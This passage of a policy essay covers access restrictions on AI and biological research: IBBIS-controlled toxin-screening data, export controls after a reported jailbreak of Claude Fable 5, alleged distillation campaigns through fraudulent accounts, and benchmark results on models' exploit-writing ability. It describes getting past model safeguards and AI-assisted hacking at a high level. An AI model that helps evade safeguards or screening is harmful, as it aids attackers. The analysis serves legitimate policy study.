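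In December 2024 Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues posted an account of the work, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues published the final paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, in *Science* on 2 October 2025. The researchers also had to decide what to do with the data and code. Other scientists needed this material to check the findings, but it included sequences designed to look harmless.

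The team gave them to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit that now controls access. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains the procedure:

1. A researcher applies to IBBIS and states their identity, employer and intended use.
2. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant work.
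3. IBBIS holds the material in several tiers according to how dangerous it is, from low-risk summaries to the software that produced the sequences.
4. An approved applicant signs an agreement, which includes a promise of confidentiality, before receiving anything.

IBBIS can release the material to everyone if the danger passes, and another organisation will take over if IBBIS closes.

This case avoided most of the problems the Partnership on AI had described. The team knew whom to warn because few companies make DNA and the screening software, and those companies could fix the problem. Most readers of *Science* can understand the result without seeing the sequences. A company can still ask for the data to test a new screening product.

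The arrangement has limits. The published paper reveals that AI design tools can get around screening, and a skilled person could use them to produce new variants. Withholding the data therefore hinders a skilled person less than a beginner. The updated software still missed 3% of the most dangerous sequences, and it does nothing about a company that doesn't screen its orders. However, the designs were computer predictions, so nobody knows how many would be poisonous.

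Omitting details from a paper may also protect people less than it used to if an AI model can supply them. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) warns that general AI models are making specialised biological tools easier to use, while automated laboratories let non-experts carry out sophisticated procedures.

A proposal published in *Science* in February 2026 would apply similar controls to biological data before anyone trains a model on them. It would sort data into five "biosecurity data levels", based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. The great majority of data would stay open. The strictest rules would cover a small amount of new data that could teach a model how to make a virus more dangerous, for example by linking changes in its genes to how easily it spreads. But vaccine researchers want some of the same data, so the scheme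 would depend on approving their access quickly.

### Cryptography and bird flu

Scientists in other fields have faced the same choice. In the late 1970s, university researchers began to publish work on cryptography, the science of secret codes, which until then had been done mostly by governments. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes, feared that its targets would learn to protect themselves. The government could legally stop some of the work. The Invention Secrecy Act allowed it to bar inventors from disclosing their inventions, and export rules classed cryptography as a weapon until 1996, as Scher and colleagues note.

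The academics and the NSA agreed to try something milder. In 1981 a study group organised by the American Council on Education recommended that authors voluntarily send their papers to the agency before publication. The NSA could ask for changes but couldn't insist on them. Many researchers took part, and the agency seldom objected.

The scheme shows that scientists will accept a review if it is quick and undemanding. There is less evidence that it kept anything important secret. RSA, one of the most important methods, had been public since 1977 and later helped to protect payments on the internet. Strong codes mainly protect people, so it is fortunate that the NSA didn't get its way more often. The comparison with AI fails here for research like the toxin sequences, which hardly anyone outside the screening business needs for protection. The NSA also knew a lot that the authors didn't, whereas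 a reviewer of AI research may have to guess at the consequences like everyone else.

The bird flu case involved a more obvious danger. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, modified the H5N1 flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half the people known to have caught it. That December, a US biosecurity advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the two papers without the details that would let others repeat the experiments.

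Public health officials wanted those details so they could look for the same mutations in wild viruses. The US government tried to find a way to send them only to people who needed them, but ran into legal and practical obstacles. In March 2012 the board looked at revised versions of the papers and changed its mind, voting unanimously in favour of Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 in favour of Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full within a few months.

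The board gave up on leaving out details partly because no one had yet built a system for sharing them with the right people. Wittmann and colleagues had such a system ready when their paper came out in 2025. The other lesson of 2012 is that the review came far too late. The experiments were finished, the papers had been sent to journals, and many people already knew roughly what was in them.

The flu papers are a good guide to handling dangerous biological data but a poor one for AI methods. Few laboratories in the world could have repeated the ferret experiments safely, and the US government had some influence over the authors because it had funded the research. Thousands of people can try a new AI training method on rented computers, and a private company usually funds the work. A government that wanted to stop such a method from spreading would have to act sooner and would have less influence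 over the researchers.

### A convenient excuse

The obvious objection to withholding research is that companies also benefit commercially from secrecy. The Partnership on AI itself warns that a company could adopt a very restrictive policy in the name of responsibility when it really wants to protect its intellectual property. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 cited both safety and competition for the same list of omissions, so readers couldn't tell which details OpenAI had withheld for safety.

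The way a company withholds its work can suggest why it does so. A company worried about misuse should be able to say roughly what kind it fears, and should be willing to show the details to qualified outsiders and publish them once the danger has passed. The IBBIS arrangement does well by these standards. DeepMind's reported embargo does badly, because holding strategic papers for a fixed six months gives Google a head start without giving anyone a flaw to fix.

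Even a secret kept for commercial reasons may give the leading company time to be careful, if Bostrom is right about close races. But the company decides how to use that time, and one that hid its method to stay ahead probably won't want to slow down.

The more serious worry is that a company might hide evidence that its own products, or AI in general, are unsafe. Some of the Financial Times' sources claimed that DeepMind had blocked a paper about weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because it might look like an attack on a rival. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers on security weaknesses and said it regularly publishes them after warning the developers. Outsiders can't easily settle a dispute like this because they can't read the unpublished paper.

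Bostrom's exception for safety techniques would help, but findings about safety can also be dangerous. A paper that explains how to defeat a model's safeguards helps both the people who repair them and the people who want to get past them. In such cases, a company can often publish the finding and withhold the dangerous part. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, publishing its test results but not the modified models.

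This works only if a company wants to publish. For companies that don't, the Partnership has suggested a pool of outside experts who would read sensitive work under a confidentiality agreement and advise on its release. A company could ignore their advice. But if the experts could announce, without describing the paper, that they disagreed with its decision, the company would find it much harder to suppress an embarrassing result.

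## The case for excluding rival states

Most restrictions described so far depend on what a person is likely to do with a model or a paper. Some people think it also matters which government that person answers to. They would sell a powerful model to an engineer in Ohio and refuse it to an equally honest engineer in Shenzhen, because the Chinese government could order the engineer in Shenzhen to hand over whatever she got from the model.

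### What a hostile government could do

Amodei's primary concern in the same Anthropic statement of July 2026 is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has. He ranks this above the dangers he wants developers to test for, because such a government could then gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people far more deeply than it can now. He considers the Chinese Communist Party the most capable threat of this kind, but not the only one.

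A government can do much more with a strong model than a criminal can, because it already has an army, a police force and its citizens' phone records. A secret police force with enough officers to read a thousandth of the country's messages could have a model read all of them. Vetting individual users doesn't help much against this, because an employee of a state laboratory can give her real name and an innocent purpose, and her government can demand the results a year later.

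This argument depends little on whether a Chinese company publishes its weights. Amodei thinks the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret and given only to the Chinese army for its drones and to the security ministry for surveillance. He therefore wants to deny China what it would need to build such a model, especially advanced chips and American models' answers.

The case for excluding rival states assumes that their governments are more dangerous than the ones that keep access. Anthropic, a US company, has not entirely trusted the US government. It refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government then moved to put the company on a supply-chain blacklist, according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. Someone can want limits on both governments and still consider China's more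 dangerous, but excluding foreigners does not prevent misuse at home.

### Learning from a rival's answers

A company that can't get an American model's weights can still try distillation. It picks the skills it wants, such as writing software, sends the American model a great many tasks that require them, and trains its own model on the answers. This gives it worked solutions that it would otherwise have to find by expensive trial and error. AI companies routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions, but most of the leading ones forbid outsiders to do it.

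Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, accused three Chinese firms of doing this to Claude in more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026). Many requests concerned programming, reasoning and the use of software tools. Anthropic also alleged that DeepSeek had asked for "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive questions, which connects the accusations to Amodei's fear of repression.

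The accounts averaged roughly 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. A provider that looked at one account at a time could easily miss the pattern. Anthropic said it had found the campaigns by comparing internet addresses, account data and behaviour across accounts, and that other companies had seen similar activity.

OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek that month in a memo to a House of Representatives committee. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reported both sets of claims for CNN, which had asked all three companies for comment. DeepSeek had not publicly answered OpenAI's accusations by then. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of the largest such campaign yet. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times,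 quoted a Chinese industry expert who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Alibaba had not replied to the newspaper's request for comment when the article was published.

In July the Trump administration accused Moonshot of illegally using Anthropic's technology to build Kimi K3. China replied that its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). In September several US agencies issued a joint advisory on Chinese distillation. China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use. It promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

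Anthropic has better evidence that Chinese companies broke its rules than that this explains how good their models are. It can see who used Claude and how often, although outsiders have to take its records largely on trust. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much another model learned from them, and DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of them. Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to the lack of evidence for the accusation against Moonshot, and some noted Kimi K3's own technical innovations. Amodei himself thinks distillation can bring China to within a few months of the United States but not level with it.

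The accusations also suggest that companies can easily get around exclusion by country. Claude wasn't available in China at the time, and the accused companies allegedly used it through false accounts and proxy networks. Anthropic wants to enforce the exclusion better and limit access to chips, since distilling on this scale takes a lot of computing power.

### Location, ownership and nationality

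Anthropic bars the use of its services in China because of what it calls "legal, regulatory, and security risks" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026). Until September 2025, a Chinese company could legally get around this by using Claude through a subsidiary abroad. Anthropic then extended the ban to organisations more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places it doesn't serve. Under this rule, a software firm in Singapore with a Chinese parent lost access even if all its staff and customers were in Singapore.

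Neither rule depends on citizenship. A Chinese citizen living in California can use Claude at home, but a Californian can't use it at work if a Chinese company owns most of her employer.

| Ground for exclusion | Who loses access | How a provider might check | Who is wrongly let in or kept out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Location | Anyone connecting from a barred country | Internet address, phone number, payment details | Lets in people with proxies and false accounts; keeps out dissidents and ordinary researchers |
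| Ownership | Companies controlled from a barred country, wherever they operate | Company records | Lets in companies that hide their owners; keeps out subsidiaries that have nothing to do with the state |
| Nationality | Foreign citizens, wherever they live | Passports or residence papers | Lets in citizens who work for a foreign government; keeps out colleagues from other countries, including allies |

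Ownership seems the most sensible ground for exclusion if the fear is that a government will put pressure on a company, since a parent company can give orders to its subsidiary. Nationality is the crudest ground, and the US government chose it in June 2026.

### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and gave Claude Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a few of Project Glasswing's partners. On 12 June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it would need a licence to transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026).

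For these purposes, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. The order covered a programmer in Toronto, a Canadian on a work visa in San Francisco and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

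Asking every customer for a passport would not have solved the problem. Many companies build a model into their own software, which may send it requests automatically, so Anthropic does not necessarily know who is behind a request. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find out which of their foreign employees could reach the models indirectly, for example through a sales platform or a programming tool.

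On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He also exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, who had been barred from the company's best models for two weeks. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained under the order until Commerce lifted it on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day, but at first restored Mythos only for some American organisations while it negotiated access for the rest of Glasswing's partners.

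### A jailbreak and two accounts of it

The order followed a report from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable that got past some of its safeguards.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the two sides disagreed about the seriousness of the jailbreak. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said it allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* quotes an unnamed official who called the order "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), another official gave the further reason that the model needed to stay locked down until the government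 had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks.

Anthropic said the jailbreak had only led Fable to find some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. It tested other models and reported that several weaker ones could find the same flaws, and that all of those it tried, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic was defending its own product, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. If they were right, a Chinese attacker could have got the same help from a Chinese model.

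The government never publicly described a specific threat. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon. S&P Global (2026) reported that he said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and referred to the work of CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that both were extremely strong.

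There was also a report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. That would be a much better reason for an export control than a jailbreak. But Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that the report came from a single source and that Anthropic said the government had never raised the matter.

Anthropic and the government settled the dispute through measures unrelated to nationality. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, although it also blocked more harmless programming requests. The company agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. An American criminal could have used the same jailbreak, and foreigners regained access to Fable once Anthropic had dealt with it. The government seems to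 have excluded foreigners because export law was its quickest tool for stopping a release. The episode is therefore poor evidence about whether keeping AI from rival states works, but it does show what happens when a government restricts access by nationality.

### Whether an answer is an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell one company that it needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. BIS had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The letter still needs a legal basis, and Lutnick relied on two provisions.

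A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Four members of the House, two from each party, questioned its use. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asks whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process the Act requires. Kessler later told the House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the kind of letter the department had sent didn't need one.

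The other provision lets BIS require a licence when a product might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. This is close to Amodei's concern. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about this, but says there is no precedent for using the provision to require a licence for every foreigner. An order limited to the listed countries would have been easier to defend, but it would have changed little in China, where Anthropic already refused to do business.

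Even a valid licence requirement applies only to exports. An American company exports a controlled design if it sends the design to an engineer in Toronto. If it shows the design to a Canadian engineer in California, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to Canada, even though nothing has crossed a border. A deemed export occurs only if the company "releases" technology or source code to the engineer. The legal question in June was whether Anthropic releases either when such an engineer types a question to Fable and reads the reply.

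Letting an engineer use an AI model remotely is probably not an export, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, because the engineer never sees the model's weights, design or source code. In a 2016 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that potential access to a technology isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. Mayer Brown adds that BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 don't treat the use of software on a remote server as an export, so long as the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote use. The House would have had less reason to pass it if BIS already had that power.

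Commerce could reply that a rival can distil a model from enough of its answers, so access amounts to a release in practice. The regulations already cover a similar case. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program's object code, the version that a computer runs, doesn't count as a deemed export, even though a determined engineer can sometimes work out the readable source code from it. Distillation may well be more practical than this, if Anthropic's accusations are correct, but that is a better reason for Congress to change the law than for Commerce to treat access as a release under the current one.

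Rozenshtein considers whether Commerce could have controlled something narrower. Weights are the clearest case of a controlled technology, but users of a hosted model never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including people needed to repair the safeguards. Individual answers might also count as technology if they helped someone build a cyberweapon, but Lutnick's letter named the models, not any particular kind of answer.

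In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that put the weights of certain closed models on the export control list. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. Harvard Law Review treats it as rescinded, while Mayer Brown refers to a policy of not enforcing it. The rule would not have settled the argument about Fable even if it had been enforced, because it covered weights and not the use of a hosted model.

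On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government after its developers in Canada lost access to the models. It argued that BIS had exceeded its powers and asked the court to set the order aside. Legion voluntarily dropped the case after the order ended, so the order's legality remains undecided (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). Officials still talk about export controls as a power they can use. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate with the voluntary review that President Trump had ordered on 2 June. In October Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, also said that export controls could keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

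### Weights that anyone can download

Export controls require suppliers to get permission before handing something over. With a hosted model, this requirement can be placed on the company that runs it, even if the company can't easily tell who its users are. Once the weights are public, people can get them without going through a supplier that could be required to seek permission.

American export rules exempt software that is already widely available, partly to protect free access to information. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that the 2025 rule on model weights made a similar exception for weights that anyone could download. As a result, the rule would have stopped an American company from selling its weights privately to a Chinese customer but not from publishing them for anyone to download.

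The government could remove the exception and require developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model. An article in Just Security argues that this would destroy what makes open models useful and probably hold back American developers, while doing little to reduce foreign risks. It would also do nothing about copies already abroad. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help, but only at the right points. The most natural points are those where someone can still refuse access, such as before chips are shipped or weights are published.

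Export law applies even less to a model like Kimi K3, which a Chinese company publishes and Americans download, because that is closer to an import. The US government has separate emergency powers over technology from foreign adversaries, but the statute behind them bars controls on "informational materials". If the government tried to use those powers against published weights, the courts would probably have to decide whether weights are informational materials.

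### Proposals to bar Chinese models

Some American officials wanted to restrict Chinese open-weight models anyway. In July 2026, they suggested measures including export controls in retaliation for distillation, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. A Lawfare article describes a proposal to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that sanctions were "on the table". These ideas prompted the letter that Nvidia and Microsoft led that month, but were still only proposals at the end of July. In September, US agencies took a much milder step and issued a joint advisory on distillation.

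Bessent's slogan was that "open source is not open season on American IP". Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that this is an argument about trade, because it treats Chinese models as unfair competition and not as a security threat. That seems right, since banning an American start-up from running Kimi K3 would not stop the Chinese army from using it or a better, unpublished model. Amodei opposes a ban for much the same reason.

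A ban might still discourage distillation by making it less profitable. But it would be clumsy, because it would punish every Chinese developer for what some of them allegedly did, along with American customers who did nothing wrong. Sanctions on a particular company would be fairer, provided the government published enough evidence for others to judge the accusation. It would need a stronger case than the one it made against Moonshot, which left a number of researchers unconvinced.

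Tech Policy Press calls banning open models "a terrible idea" but, like Amodei, would hold them to the same safety requirements as closed ones.

### Allies, foreign staff and science

The June order affected friendly countries immediately. Axios reported that the loss of the models had stunted allies' ability to defend their computer systems. Legion told the court that the harm to its business was "immediate, irreparable, and existential", since its competitors could move ahead while it waited. Companies often use such strong language in lawsuits, but a firm with developers in Canada did have to find another model overnight.

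Some customers began looking for suppliers that the US government couldn't switch off. Dawn reported growing interest in open models, especially Chinese ones, after the order. It also reported that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on the marketplace OpenRouter fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. The order came in mid-June, so most of that fall must have had other causes, such as price. Still, the shutdown gave foreign companies a new reason to run models on their own servers, and many of the best models they can download are Chinese.

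The United States could make this worse by restricting its own open models. Just Security argues that ending open-weight development in America probably wouldn't slow China down and would leave the governments, universities and start-ups that adapt open models with Chinese ones. The United States would lose much of its influence over everyone else in order to keep its models from its rivals.

Foreign staff are a particular problem for a rule based on nationality, because American AI companies depend on them. Rozenshtein warns that controlling weights this way would make it very difficult for the companies to recruit foreign researchers, and could threaten the lead the controls are meant to protect. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden administration, said in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the administration had generally exempted foreigners inside the United States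 from its controls on emerging technologies because of how restricting them would affect American business.

Research would suffer too, since international teams build many advanced models. To obey an order like the one in June, an American university would have to keep some members of a laboratory from using a model that their colleagues were using. Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup, Not an Overhaul* also warns that if allies see American policy as unpredictable, they may start to develop AI separately.

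Nearly all these drawbacks come from excluding people in friendly countries. A rule aimed at companies controlled by a rival state, such as Anthropic's rule on ownership, would avoid most of them. It would still shut out some honest people. A biologist in Singapore whose employer has a Chinese parent company may want a model only for cancer research, but vetting could not establish whether the Chinese government will one day ask for her results. Supporters of exclusion have to accept that she loses access because of something she can't control.

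## Whether release helps attackers or defenders more

Nvidia argued in a July 2026 letter that defenders need AI as strong as whatever attackers are using, and Amodei replied that broad access might just as easily favour the attackers. Both predictions are plausible, and the answer probably differs from one release to the next. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out what one would need to know to judge a particular release. It deals mainly with deliberate misuse and leaves out the other benefits of openness, so a paper that helps attackers more than defenders could still deserve publication because it is useful for medicine or industry.

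### What each side would do with a paper

Suppose a laboratory has worked out how to imitate anyone's voice from a short recording. Fraudsters would be interested in the method, since by 2019 some had already faked a chief executive's voice over the phone.

Publishing a method does less damage if criminals would work it out themselves or get it from other criminals anyway. Researchers often add that another laboratory will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe refuse to count this because every laboratory could use the same excuse, and they want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to make. That is a sensible way to choose a policy, but it doesn't predict the effect of one decision. If a rival really is about to publish, a laboratory that waits alone prevents very little.

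Criminals also have to be able to use what they read, which takes much less skill with a finished program than with a description. The people who gain most are skilled enough to apply the work but couldn't have discovered it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Within this zone, a new idea helps a strong team that was close to finding it, code helps weaker teams, and weights help people who can't afford to train a model.

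Defenders may also have the knowledge already. A warning about voice fraud adds little if every bank has heard of it, and large technology companies employ researchers who could probably have made the discovery themselves. If defenders learn something new from the paper, its value depends on how many of them will work on a fix, whether a good one exists and how quickly it can spread. A website's owner can change its code for every visitor at once, while a bank has to persuade its customers one at a time to stop trusting familiar voices.

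Knowledge that helps one side can also help the other. A published program for detecting fake voices helps banks, but a fraudster can test fakes on it until one goes undetected.

### Locks, centrifuges and software

Most of these points favor disclosing software flaws. Attackers may well find a flaw without help, since finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. The software's maker can often patch it within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically.

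In other fields, publication helps defenders less. In 2003 the computer security researcher Matt Blaze showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Nuclear research is a more extreme case, because the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help its neighbours defend against one.

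Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI researchers had borrowed arguments for publishing from computer security without checking whether they still applied. Aaron Gokaslan, who had helped rebuild GPT-2, told them that software flaws often stay secret for only about a month, and criticized OpenAI for waiting much longer. But a month is enough for a software flaw because the maker can fix it in that time, and nobody could have made the public less trusting of written text by March 2019.

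Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to exploit human habits more often than software flaws, because AI imitates people. For example, people rely on recognising each other's voices, and no software update can change that. A detector for fake voices might help, but an attacker can train an AI system to evade it. A phone company would also have to monitor people's calls to use a detector, which would sometimes flag a real person as fake. They tentatively concluded that publishing would make security worse in a significant fraction of cases in AI, and more often than in computer security.

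Shevlane and Dafoe's argument still works well for fakes. The fake sexual images that Kapoor and colleagues studied had known victims, and no patch would have protected them. The argument works less well for the models that worried governments in 2026, because those models attack software, which defenders can patch. By the same reasoning, these models should be one of the better cases for openness in AI.

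Once the maker fixes a published flaw, attacks that depend on it stop working. But if someone publishes a model that finds flaws, defenders have to repair every flaw it can find, including those in software nobody maintains and in code not yet written. They can do this only if they find and repair flaws faster than attackers find and use them. Project Glasswing's partners, who had a strong model before the public did, still found that repairs couldn't keep up with discoveries.

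### How much protection would be enough?

A simple model can illustrate how much defenders have to achieve before publication makes people safer. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that an attack succeeds with probability p₀ if a method stays secret and p₁ if it becomes public. Publication also lets a share d of possible targets protect themselves completely. An attacker who chooses targets at random then succeeds with probability p₁(1 − d), so publication lowers the harm when

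p₁(1 − d) < p₀, or in other words d > 1 − p₀/p₁.

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 attacks succeed if the method stays secret (p₀ = 0.10), and 250 would succeed after publication if nobody were protected (p₁ = 0.25). Publication then reduces harm only if defenders protect more than 60% of targets. If they protect 80%, 50 attacks succeed, and if they protect only 30%, 175 do. If attackers already have most of the ability, with p₀ at 0.20, defenders need to protect only a little over 20% of targets.

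The model assumes that publication doesn't change the number of attacks. If attacks became easier and twice as many people tried them, defenders would have to protect more than 80% of targets instead of 60%. The model also assumes that attackers can't tell which targets are protected. If they can, they will attack the unprotected ones, and protecting most targets may hardly reduce the number of successful attacks. Finally, the model treats every successful attack as equally bad and leaves out any good that publication does outside security.

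Its most serious omission is that attackers can use a release on the first day, while defenders need time to write and install a fix. Suppose that attacks arrive steadily over a year and that 80% of targets get protection all at once, after a delay. If the delay is three months, the average success rate of attacks over the year is 0.10, the same as without publication. It is about 0.07 if the delay is one month and about 0.23 if it is eleven months. Publication can therefore be good or bad with the same defence and the same attackers, depending on how quickly the protection arrives.

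Nobody has measured how much stronger a real AI model makes attackers, or how many targets defenders would protect. Capability tests give some idea of the first, but much less of the second.

### GLM-5.3's own scores

Z.ai tested GLM-5.3's ability to find flaws separately from its ability to exploit them. Z.ai's model card gives the following results.

| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
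| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CyberGym | Find known flaws in source code and confirm them | 84.5% | 77.2% | 80.0% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | Get as far as possible in exploiting a given flaw in Chrome | 54.4% | 24.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym | Build as many working attacks as possible in six hours each, out of 869 tasks | 130 | 39 | 70 | 247 | 293 |

(Baptista and Chen give the Anthropic figures as those of Mythos 5.)

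GLM-5.3 was slightly ahead of the American models at finding flaws and well behind them at exploiting them. This combination is fairly good for defenders, because they can often repair a flaw without exploiting it, while a criminal needs a working attack. The advantage is limited, because defenders also write exploits to find out which flaws are urgent. GLM-5.3 also more than tripled its predecessor's score on ExploitGym in two months.

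Z.ai produced these results itself, and nobody had independently verified them when it announced the model. Some of the methods also make the scores hard to interpret. On ExploitBench, Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 credit for anything it achieved in any of three attempts. On ExploitGym, it adjusted the time limit for how fast each model produces text, so a model's actual running time could differ from the stated six hours.

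### Two governments test Kimi K3

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 a few days before Moonshot AI was due to release the weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of break-in, in which an attacker can run any code on the target, on any of the 41 tasks.

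The institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The network has about 20 machines, and an attacker has to complete 32 steps in order, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 got to step 17 and GLM-5.2 to step 11, while the most capable American models completed 28.5 steps. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it in six and seven out of ten.

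The institutes concluded from that one success that Kimi K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own, if somebody told it to and gave it a way in. A real company might be harder to attack, since the simulation had no staff watching for intruders, didn't penalise the model for setting off alarms, and was designed so that it could be completed. The institutes called the assessment preliminary and based their overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

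A criminal may be closer to the frontier than this comparison suggests. The institutes switched off the American models' external safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

### Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3

In August, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* took Kimi K3's results as a sign that "the alarm may exceed the threat". But Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned on 17 August that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

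Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that the model significantly increased what malicious hackers could do. According to Kumari, it produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind Project Glasswing. On a harder test that Anthropic developed, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in none.

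GLM-5.3 did much better than Kimi K3, but it doesn't match the best closed models. Ahmed (2026), in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, reported the claim under a headline that could suggest otherwise, but Mythos Preview was more than five months old by then. GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in about 12% of attempts, compared with about 49% for the best models in the July government tests, though the two sets of tests may have differed in other ways.

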